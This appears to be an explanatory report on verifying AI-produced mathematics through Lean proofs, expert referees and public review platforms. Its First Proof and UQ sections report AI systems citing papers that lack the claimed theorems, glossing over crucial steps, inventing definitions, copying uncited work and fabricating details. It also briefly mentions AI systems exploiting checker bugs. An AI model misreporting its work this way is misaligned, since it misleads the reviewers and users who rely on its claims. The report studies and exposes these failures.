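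Some of the arguments are short enough to follow without Lean. Problem #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, states that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, for n ≥ k. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. GPT-6 Astra's proof considers every ordering of the graph's vertices and adds up the number of neighbours of the first vertex in each. In a graph with m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and the vertices' neighbour counts add up to 2m. The proof then shows by induction that if the graph lacks some tree with k vertices, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain every tree with k vertices.

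A Lean proof may also certify less than the argument behind it. The formal disproof of #74 shows only that an almost bipartite graph needs at most three colours when the number of edges one has to delete to make it bipartite stays within some slowly growing limit. Adamczewski and Bloom think the argument works for a limit of about log n / log log n, but Lean's kernel has not checked that stronger claim.

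Progress has been much faster outside the controlled runs. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) as solved, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The page separates solutions found in scored runs, in Epoch AI's other attempts, and by outsiders. The 25% can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 3% because outsiders had no common budget or limit on attempts.

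### The earlier run on 353 statements

A few months before the Erdős benchmark, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried a similar approach on a larger set. They gave AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, all 353 Erdős problem statements then in the Formal Conjectures library. *Formal Conjectures* describes a development version in which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof with gaps and revises it in response to Lean's error messages, while the specialised prover AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps.

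The system resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. *Formal Conjectures* calls these nine Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that they come from only seven, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They consider four of the seven (#26, #125, #152 and #846) unambiguously resolved. For #26, the system disproved a weaker variant, which is a stronger result than disproving the original.

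The other three are less clear:

- Problem #741 uses the word "density", which has several meanings for infinite sets. In one part of the problem, the system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and under a third meaning the question is still open. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved.
- Problem #12 has three parts, and the system settled two of them.
- For #138, the system settled only a variant, though Erdős had posed this one too.

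Problem #138 is also in FrontierMath Erdős, but in a different form. When a problem contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This makes each success in the newer benchmark easier to interpret. It also means the similar success rates, 2.5% and 3%, are not evidence that the two systems are equally good.

### When the formal statement is not the intended one

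In the run on 353 statements, the kernel correctly accepted all nine results, but people still disagreed about how many problems those results settled. The disagreement was about statement fidelity, which is whether a formal statement matches the original problem. This is the main weakness that remains after a reliable checker has checked the proof.

People who maintain libraries of formal statements regularly make such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In 252 of them, the original text was clear and the person or system translating it made the mistake. The most common type, with 140 cases, was misrepresenting the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 103 came from misunderstanding how Lean represents mathematical objects. For example, one definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean assigns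 a coefficient of 0, which is even, to every power above the polynomial's degree, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

In the other 39 cases, the original text was incomplete or wrong. The library's example of a mathematical error in a source is Erdős Problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously without known earlier literature. Trying to formalise a problem can also improve it. Problem #978, about values of polynomials that are not divisible by certain powers, needed several extra conditions that nobody noticed until people tried to write it in Lean.

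The library's developers audited 100 of its statements, including solved research problems, textbook results and simple tests, and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the intended problem but were at least as hard, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. The error rate may be different for open problems, because their definitions are often more complicated and nobody has a correct proof to test them against.

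Even if only 3 statements in 100 are weakened, they can account for most of the accepted proofs when almost all the genuine problems are too hard. Take 1,000 open conjectures, of which 30 were accidentally stated in an easier form than intended. If a system proves half of those and 1% of the rest, Lean will accept about 25 proofs, and 15 of them will be of the weakened statements. A validator's precision falls for the same reason when right answers are rare. Provers such as AlphaProof are regularly run on the library's statements, and when people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements.

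These unwanted proofs help reveal errors in formal statements. If a system easily proves a famous conjecture, or disproves an easy special case that mathematicians know to be true, the statement or one of its definitions is probably wrong. This test is less likely to catch a statement that is as hard as the original but means something else. The library also has 2,144 small test statements, nearly all with proofs, that check whether definitions work as expected. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution.

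It also helps to write the statement before anyone has a solution. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean version uses an existing statement from the library with only technical changes, so OpenAI could not have adjusted the statement's meaning to fit the proof. An early statement can still be wrong. One for Erdős Problem #124 had an unintended extra assumption, and the AI-generated proof was valid for the intended problem only because it happened not to use that assumption.

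### Two correct answers to the wrong questions

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can predict its own success and found two such errors. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes, and try to solve them. Of the 92 that were still open when the model made its predictions, it answered 11, and Lean accepted all 11. Khaitan and colleagues counted only nine as solutions, because the other two (L2 and L30) were correct for the wording on the list but didn't solve the problems that mathematicians had posed.

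L2 concerns smooth convex functions f of two variables. For each f, w is the determinant of the matrix of f's second derivatives, raised to a power a. An equation requires a certain weighted sum of w's second derivatives to be 0. According to the version on the list, if a is not between −2/3 and −1/3, every f that satisfies this equation and a further technical condition is a quadratic polynomial.

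This wording allows a = 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so w is constant, its second derivatives are 0, and every suitable f satisfies the equation. The model proposed f(x, y) = (x² + y²)/2 + x⁴, which is convex and meets the technical condition but is not quadratic, so it refutes the conjecture as written. The mathematicians who posed the conjecture were interested in nonzero values of a, for which the equation does restrict f.

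L30 concerns varifolds, which are generalised surfaces whose pieces can have different weights. The claim was that a varifold in equilibrium that touches a smooth minimal surface closely enough at a point must lie within that surface near the point. The model started with a flat plane and added parallel planes above it, at heights such as 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, with weights e⁻¹⁶, e⁻⁶⁴ and e⁻²⁵⁶. The weights shrink so quickly that the whole collection touches the base plane as closely as the claim requires. But some of the added planes pass through every region around a point on the base plane, however small. The original conjecture allows only whole-number weights, which rules out this construction.

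Nine of the 11 answers that Lean accepted (82%) solved the intended problem. Eleven answers are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that even a perfect checker can accept an answer to the wrong problem when the formal statement omits a condition. Comparator would have accepted both counterexamples if the organisers' own statements had contained the same gaps.

### Proofs that assume part of the mathematics

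The nine answers that did count have a different limitation, because Mathlib lacks many concepts that geometric analysis needs, such as varifolds and mean-curvature flow, in which a surface moves according to how sharply it bends. Where Lean could not express part of a problem, Khaitan and colleagues added the missing geometric facts to the theorem as explicit assumptions. The kernel then checked that the conclusion follows if those facts are true.

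In two linked problems about magnetic fields, the Lean proof assumes a compactness lemma, which guarantees that a sequence of approximate solutions has a limit of the right kind. The kernel checked the argument built on this lemma but not the lemma itself. According to the study's abstract, such assumptions affect "a couple of questions", but its appendix describes unproved background facts or formulas in all nine solutions, which suggests that they are more common. The researchers formalised 13 problems, and the appendix's inventory marks only the files for L2 and L30 as free of geometric assumptions.

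The assumptions may well be true, since many are standard theorems that experts accept. But checking a proof's axioms doesn't reveal them, because they are part of the theorem's statement. All these proofs could use only Lean's standard axioms and still depend on mathematics that nobody has formalised. In a discussion of standards for AI proofs, Rute (2025) argued that an extra axiom might be justified for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The same concern applies to added assumptions, and readers need to check each one. The Erdős benchmark doesn't allow added assumptions, because the theorem proved must be identical to the organisers' statement.

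### Using models to check statements

Khaitan and colleagues used language models to check whether Lean statements matched their sources. One model translated the statements back into literal English, with instructions to preserve any errors. Another compared the translation with the source and listed discrepancies, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion. This resembles UQ's cycle consistency check, in which a model infers the question from the answer.

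The check found two real faults in an early draft. One Lean statement, for a counterexample about the surface area of convex bodies, left out the rescaling that connected two sets of coordinates. This made one of its assumptions impossible to satisfy, so the theorem would have been vacuously true. The Lean theorem for L30 had dropped the requirement that the weights in the counterexample were not whole numbers. Khaitan and colleagues corrected both statements.

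After the corrections, the model judge rated all 13 statements as faithful, including those for L2 and L30. It had therefore restored the detail about weights in L30 without objecting that the original conjecture ruled out such weights, probably because the written version it used for comparison had the same gap as the Lean version. A model comparing two texts won't detect an error that both contain unless it also knows what the mathematicians meant.

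This check brings back some of the weaknesses of model judges, but in a much smaller part of the work. The model only has to decide whether a short formal statement matches a written one, not whether a long argument is right, and it has a reference text to compare with, which UQ's validators lacked. A person can repeat the comparison without reading the proof, though they may have to read the definitions behind the statement. But if the judge misses an unfaithful statement, the kernel cannot correct the mistake, and a proof of the wrong theorem will look completely verified.

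These 13 cases don't show how often such a judge is wrong. Researchers could measure this by changing some correct Lean statements, then counting how many changes the judge detects and how many correct statements it rejects. They would have to include cases where the written source itself lacks a condition, since that was the problem with L2 and L30.

A contributor to the Lean Zulip forum called it "an easy trap" to let an AI generate the statement file for a checker that assumes the file is trustworthy. The 18 AI-written statements in the Erdős benchmark carry this risk, so Bloom's review matters more there than anything Comparator does. The Formal Conjectures library uses models more cautiously than Khaitan and colleagues did, to flag possible errors for people to examine.

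### Lean or a separate program for each problem

Epoch AI runs both FrontierMath Erdős, which uses Lean, and FrontierMath: Open Problems, which does not. It says it avoided Lean in the latter to include problems that are hard to formalise today, to measure mathematical ability separately from skill in formalisation, and to avoid obscure bugs that AI systems might exploit. Adamczewski and Bloom reply to some of these points by listing the drawbacks of custom programs, and they admit that Lean has drawbacks too.

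Whether Lean or a verifier program covers more questions depends on the field. Most of Erdős's problems are in number theory and combinatorics, where a few definitions from Mathlib are often enough to state a question. There, Lean can check proofs of general claims that no verifier program could test, and models also get credit for disproofs. In geometric analysis, however, the study by Khaitan and colleagues shows that researchers may be unable to state the problem in Lean without assuming part of the mathematics.

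Neither format covers everything mathematicians value. If a model proved that an Erdős conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, experts might consider the question settled for now. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark would give no credit for such a proof.

Epoch AI's point about formalisation skill is the strongest of the three, especially when a model fails. An OpenAI model's proof about unit distances, the subject of Erdős problem #90, was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version others later wrote has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was not in Mathlib. A human author can cite such a theorem in one line. A model that found this proof during the Erdős benchmark could have spent its whole $300 budget on the formalisation and scored zero.

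Formalisation is difficult for current models even when the mathematics is known. *Formal Conjectures* reports a test on the same 100 audited statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest easier. Claude Opus 5 did best, proving 68 when it could use Lean's tools. Four statements could not be proved as written, which leaves 28 unexplained failures. Some of these may reflect mathematical difficulty, since the models did not necessarily have the published proofs. The failures are still a reason to treat the 0% scores on open problems as weak evidence about mathematical ability.

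The worry about bugs seems less serious so far. Epoch AI acknowledges that there "surely are" bugs in Lean but expects false positives to be very rare and fairly easy to recognise. In December 2025, Rute also thought AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks, though he expected this could become more common. Custom programs can have bugs too, and Epoch AI withdrew two problems from its other benchmark because their checking programs could miss correct solutions. Many more people use Lean's kernel than any of those programs, so someone is more likely to find its faults. But a serious fault in the kernel could affect all 68 conjectures, while a fault in a custom program affects one problem.

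If the formal statement is right, a solution accepted in the Erdős benchmark is stronger evidence than one that has only passed a custom numerical test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have had a correct argument that it couldn't formalise. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* quotes the researchers behind the 353-statement run, who suggest a more modest use for formal proofs, as a filter to decide which proofs "merit human review". Experts could then spend less time searching for false steps and more time checking whether the result answers the original question and contains anything new.

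## Expert referees

Lean can check a proof only after someone has written it in Lean, and nobody has done this for most research answers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that only 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate. Someone has to check the answers to the other 216 or so by reading arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose.

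Some questions would need human readers even if formalising them took no effort. Problem 9 in First Proof's second batch is to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain whole numbers from algebra, which means describing, for each number, a collection of exactly that many objects. Three AI systems found correct descriptions, each different from the others and from the one the problem's authors had in mind. The referees thought one simple but rather contrived and the other two slightly unnatural. A proof checker could confirm that such a description gives the right numbers, but mathematicians have to decide whether it is a good answer.

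First Proof is the best-documented trial of expert grading. It ran three batches of ten problems in 2026. When the AI systems attempted the problems, the only known solutions were unpublished ones by the mathematicians who had contributed them.

### The informal first batch

Nobody formally graded the answers from February's open trial. Mathematicians discussed them on a Zulip forum until they reached a rough consensus.

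OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. Its *First Proof submissions* describes the work as "a fast sprint" and says that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI believed at least five of its attempts had succeeded. Publicly available models did worse. They produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two of the proofs were correct.

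In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt, a mathematician on Epoch AI's editorial board, estimates that the models together solved "maybe eight" of the ten. He adds that they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Checking all this was harder than the organisers had expected, and they recruited referees for the second batch.

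### How the referees graded the second batch

The organisers ran the second batch themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which an expert had already checked. The systems got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.

One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to develop and check an answer. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil produced no solution to Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

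The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from lists suggested by the problem authors. They replaced the systems' names with random animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. Most of the work took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Referees could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgements. They chose between four verdicts:

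- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing the flaw would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** it is not clear that the strategy can be saved.

The first two verdicts count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions matters most. The organisers told unsure referees to call a gap minor if they would not need to see the correction, because they were confident that a mathematician in the field could make it. Otherwise the gap was major. An editorial board then read the reports and settled on one verdict per solution.

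Correctness mattered most. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be rated "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations, so a journal would have rejected some of the proofs that passed. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2, about a variant of the Möbius band, followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places and reused his terminology and labels without citing him. The organisers say a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper immediately for this.

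### The verdicts

*First Proof Second Batch* gives these verdicts and costs:

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
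| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
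| **Cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and the referees judged five of those essentially flawless. ProofCouncil might well have passed Problem 6 too, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did so without a harness. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's total as "six or seven". Momus might also have done better if technical faults had not corrupted parts of its run.

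Systems that cost more did not reliably solve more problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and solved two problems that ChatGPT did not. The Moonshot Harness cost 41 times as much and solved the same five problems as ChatGPT.

The time people had needed to solve a problem was also a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 had taken its authors four to five months in all, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on its main difficulty.

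One of the seven successes is an incomplete answer. In Problem 3, several coins each come up heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The problem is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. For example, p = 0.6 fails for two coins of weight 1/2, because the total reaches 0.6 only if both come up heads, which has probability 0.36.

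Nobody knows the full answer. The authors suspect that the claim holds for every p up to 1/3, but they had proved it only up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and proved the claim for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It missed the authors' main idea, but its result for p = 2/k appears to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

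A model judge gave much higher scores on the same ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a UCLA system that counted all ten as passes. A language model had accepted complete proofs of nine, including Problem 4, and a partial answer to Problem 3. Ansatz may be better than the four systems that the referees graded, or its judge may be more lenient than the referees. Jiang and colleagues say these results are different from expert validation.

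### How far the referees agreed

The recorded disagreements among referees were mostly small. On ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and another chose "minor revisions". All three referees of ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 recommended major revisions, though one thought it bordered on a rejection. The editors describe no case in which one referee would have passed a solution and another would have failed it.

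The hardest decision they describe was on ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8. The referees debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection. The proof depended on a claim that ProofCouncil presented as known, but one of the two sources it cited for the claim covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution.

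The referees' agreement doesn't show that they were right, because they may have shared the same blind spots. They could talk to one another, and at least some had the author's proof for comparison. The organisers did not measure how often referees accept a wrong proof. They could do so by slipping in solutions with known errors, just as researchers test validators on questions with known answers.

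### Proofs that skip the hardest step

The referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems handled routine steps in great detail but glossed over the difficult ones. At the crucial point, a system would justify a claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that did not contain it.

ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 is the most extreme case. ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove, attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, who wrote the problem, and then deduced the answer in a few easy steps. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

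On Problem 3, the Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT both claimed more than the authors had been able to prove. Each solution relied on two lemmas that were not in the published sources it cited for them. The referees found a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. Even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply an open conjecture.

Momus made a different kind of mistake on Problem 10. It invented a definition of the property it was supposed to prove and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that property in the problem's setting, so its argument had nothing to do with the question.

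Errors of this kind are hard to find. Mathematicians usually skip what is easy and write out what is hard, so a reader can use the amount of detail to judge where the difficulty lies. In these proofs the amount of detail is misleading, because pages of correct calculation build confidence and the one sentence that matters looks like a routine remark. Litt describes a related problem in which a model makes a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

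A false citation takes time to expose, because the referee has to find the paper and compare its exact conditions with the claim. If the paper doesn't contain the claim, the claim may still be true. The referee then has to work out whether it is true and how hard it would be to prove, which can be a research problem. The referees of Problem 8 spent a lot of time on this and found only some ideas for a proof.

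### Two attempts at Problem 5

Problem 5 shows how small the difference between a correct proof and a failed one can look. It concerns a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, with both ends fixed at height 0. The curve smooths out the way heat spreads along a rod, while random noise shakes it at every point. It also gets an upward push from a Dirac delta, which is infinitely strong but acts only where the curve's height is exactly 0.

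An invariant measure is a probability distribution for the curve's shape that stays the same as the curve changes over time. The problem is to prove or disprove that there is at most one. The authors had proved that there is at most one after four to five weeks of work.

Jonathan Mattingly, one of the three authors, had written down in advance why the problem was hard. The extra push on the random process is too irregular for several classical methods to work directly, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares the probabilities of a process with and without such a push. The authors used newer techniques to show, roughly, that the curve's starting shape matters less and less over time.

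ProofCouncil divided time into short intervals in a carefully chosen way and applied the stochastic sewing lemma to bound the effect of the push. The bound showed that the push was a small enough disturbance for Girsanov's theorem to apply after all. It follows that, at any fixed later time, the curve has probability zero of being in any set of shapes that has probability zero in the long-run distribution of the same process without the push. A classical argument then shows that there is at most one invariant measure.

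The authors had also used the sewing lemma, but differently. ProofCouncil's intermediate result is somewhat stronger than theirs because it holds after a finite time and not only in the long run. All three referees rated the proof, which cost $313 to produce, essentially flawless, though they wanted an earlier explanation of why its main lemma was important.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof, at a cost of $11. It correctly showed that an invariant measure exists, which mathematicians already knew. Its argument that there is only one required a property to hold for every starting shape of the curve, and it cited a theorem for this.

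The theorem guarantees the property only for *almost* every starting shape, meaning all except a set with probability zero under the known invariant measure. A second invariant measure could be concentrated on exactly those exceptional shapes, so the theorem doesn't rule one out. ChatGPT had called this the "key point" in its solution. All three referees rejected the proof, and the organisers note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

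### The third batch

First Proof repeated the test in October with ten new problems, whose human proofs could now be up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Siege, a new version of ProofCouncil, and two other harnesses, MerLean and Humanize. About 30 referees again graded anonymous solutions over two days. They now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so poor citations no longer affected the verdict on the mathematics. Wrong answers could earn negative scores.

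First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. According to Jiang and colleagues, MerLean solved four and Siege solved three, leaving five unanswered. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra as one of its two models, so its harness seems to have made the results worse.

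Costs also fell. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, or about $5 per correct answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost about $23 per passing solution in June.

First Proof describes both results as two more than in the previous batch. That matches the June table for OpenAI's model, but for ProofCouncil it matches only if Problem 6, which the system never answered, counts as a success. The problems and scoring also changed between batches, and with ten problems in each, a gain of two could be due to chance. Still, nine out of ten is a very high score on problems that specialists chose for their difficulty.

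Writing and citation improved less. In June the referees found missing or wrong references in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. They later judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's October solutions still received negative average scores for exposition. Poor exposition makes the referees' work harder, because they have to reconstruct what a proof means before they can check it.

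### When the referees don't know the answer

In First Proof, knowing the answer was enough for a referee to reject some solutions, such as Momus's attempts to prove false statements on Problems 1 and 8. On an open problem, a referee can't tell in advance which conclusion is wrong. An open problem also has no author who can explain where the real difficulty lies, as Mattingly did, although experts often know where earlier attempts failed.

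However, the referees could have found many of the errors they found without knowing the answer. In its solution to Problem 4, Momus stated two inequalities about boxes in four dimensions. One referee pointed out that making both boxes c times larger multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold at every scale. The counterexample to Moonshot's lemma in Problem 3 didn't depend on the answer either. A lemma that would also settle a famous conjecture is suspicious whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

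Length may be a bigger obstacle. First Proof limited solutions in the second batch to 12 pages. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* puts its length at 1,147 pages, more than twice the maximum combined length of the 39 solutions from June. OpenAI has left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with the proof, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, so other experts can't look for errors yet.

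Referees may still have to read a paper that comes with a Lean proof. In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Anyone who wants to learn from the paper or build on it still has to check it.

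Errors also come to light after publication. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within four days of releasing results on 372 problems. They say repairs are normal in research mathematics. These 17 cases, about 5% of the problems, are only the faults found so far, and four days is too short for experts to read hundreds of papers.

### The cost in experts' time

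Thirty referees working for two days is 60 days of expert time. In June, that came to about a day and a half per solution, or three and a half days per passing solution. These figures exclude the time of the editors, the people who wrote the problems, and the experts who checked the human proofs beforehand. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost $117 to produce, and grading them took about 15 days of expert time.

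Expert refereeing was practical for First Proof partly because so many of the solutions were correct. If only 2% had been correct and each solution had taken as long to read, the referees would have spent 77 days for every correct proof. At the same reading time per paper, the papers in OpenAI's October release that lack a complete Lean certificate would take about 330 expert-days, and many may be longer than 12 pages.

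First Proof gives each referee modest research funding. It has accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and uses some of the money to assess solutions. Companies whose systems are in the test therefore help pay for the grading, which is one reason it is important to hide the systems' names.

Experts who check the companies' own announcements may not be paid. OpenAI also announced in October that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is checking the result with two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. He says they are not being paid, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. In an open letter, the group stressed that their involvement does not certify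 the result and asked how mathematicians should reward people who do this work.

The choice of referees is also in dispute. An independent panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton advised companies on 25 October not to choose in advance who sees a result first. The panel warned that this gives experts unequal access, lends the company the chosen experts' reputation and biases the selection. It recommended that companies post results in scientific repositories they don't control, along with formal proofs and an account of how they selected the problems.

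## Public review by communities

If companies post their results publicly, as the Princeton panel recommends, anyone can volunteer to check them. UQ has relied on volunteers to check answers since 2025. Mathematicians also discuss claimed solutions on the forum of Bloom's Erdős Problems website.

### How the UQ-Platform works

Nie and colleagues built a website, the UQ-Platform, with a page for each of UQ's 500 questions. Each page shows the models' answers, the validator's verdicts and any human reviews. Reviewers rate whether an answer is correct and how confident they are. Model developers can submit new answers, but they must name the system and include the full prompt so that others can repeat the attempt and check the prompt for hints. Developers can also add reviews written by their own models, but the site ranks models only by how many of their solutions people have confirmed.

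Nie and colleagues describe the site as a version of Stack Exchange that accepts AI answers, which Stack Exchange's own forums heavily restrict. They invite the people who asked the questions to judge the answers, and they thank 24 people in their paper for doing so. An asker is usually the best judge of whether an answer addresses the question, but someone who could not solve a problem may miss a mistake in the solution.

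### The verdicts of September 2025

By 22 September 2025, 144 of the 500 questions had at least one answer that had passed the validator. Reviewers had checked 91 of these questions and judged 10 solved. Six of the 10 were in mathematics, and one each came from the forums on physics, statistics, programming and old computers.

| Model | Answers that passed the validator | Answers people checked | Answers they judged right |
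|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Number of different questions** | 144 | 91 | 10 |

The models' figures add up to more than the bottom row because several models sometimes passed the same question. On the "diamond" subset of especially popular questions, reviewers checked three answers and found all of them wrong.

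Nie and colleagues warn that the checked answers are biased towards wrong ones, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A reviewer can reject a proof after finding one false step, but has to follow every step to accept it. Right answers to hard questions are therefore more likely to stay unchecked. The models solved between 7% of the 144 questions, if none of the 53 unchecked ones has a right answer, and 44%, if all of them do. The true figure is probably much closer to 7%, given how often the validator accepted wrong answers on exam questions.

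The same bias makes it hard to compare models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3 of 10 reviewed answers right and o3 got 1 of 25, but reviewers didn't choose the answers at random, so o3's may have included more that were easy to reject.

### An accepted answer and a rejected one

One of the ten solved questions is about Miller's planet in the film *Interstellar*, which orbits so close to a black hole that time there runs 60,000 times slower than far away. According to one paper, radiation left over from the Big Bang would heat the planet to about 890 °C, because the radiation gains energy as it falls towards the black hole. A user of the Physics forum could account for only 42 kelvins (−231 °C) and asked how to get the rest.

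o4-mini described a general method. For a given black hole and orbit, one traces rays of light from the planet back to the sky, works out how much energy each has gained, and adds up the heat. It then explained the 890 °C as 42 kelvins from gravity, which the planet's speed multiplies by "a few tens". It did not calculate that factor. The asker would have liked to see the calculation but wrote that "I would accept that as a StackExchange answer".

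However, the explanation contradicts the method. By o4-mini's formula, if gravity raises the frequency of the radiation tenfold, the temperature also rises tenfold. The figure of 42 kelvins is based on the temperature rising only by the fourth root of ten, about 1.8 times. The asker had made this mistake first, and o4-mini repeated it and attributed it to the paper, so the asker was unlikely to notice it.

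One rejected answer was o3-pro's reply to a question from the Science Fiction & Fantasy forum. A user had asked for the title of a 1970s story in which a man wakes from suspended animation to find that society has collapsed. He rescues a child, whose mother tells him that the enemy look like him, meaning that they are African American. o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's *The Year of the Quiet Sun* (1970) and matched it to almost every detail the user remembered. It added that the book had 150 to 180 pages and often appeared in anthologies. Another user pointed out that the editions have 192, 221 or 252 pages and that the story had appeared in only one omnibus, and asked how far anyone could trust the rest of the answer.

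The asker thought o3-pro had probably found the right book. Nie and colleagues posted the answer on the forum, where someone deleted it. Another user then cited it in an answer that named the same book, and the asker accepted that answer. UQ still lists o3-pro's answer as incorrect because part of it was wrong.

The reviewers in these two cases applied different standards. One accepted a useful answer with a gap, and the other rejected a correct title because of false details. At least two of the other accepted answers are borderline. In one, the asker already knew a geometric way to evaluate an integral and wanted a more standard technique. o3-pro treated the integral as a flow through a surface, which is still fairly geometric. One of the paper's co-authors, a doctoral student in mathematics, judged the answer correct but wasn't sure it would satisfy the asker. With only ten solved questions,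 a few different verdicts would change the total a lot.

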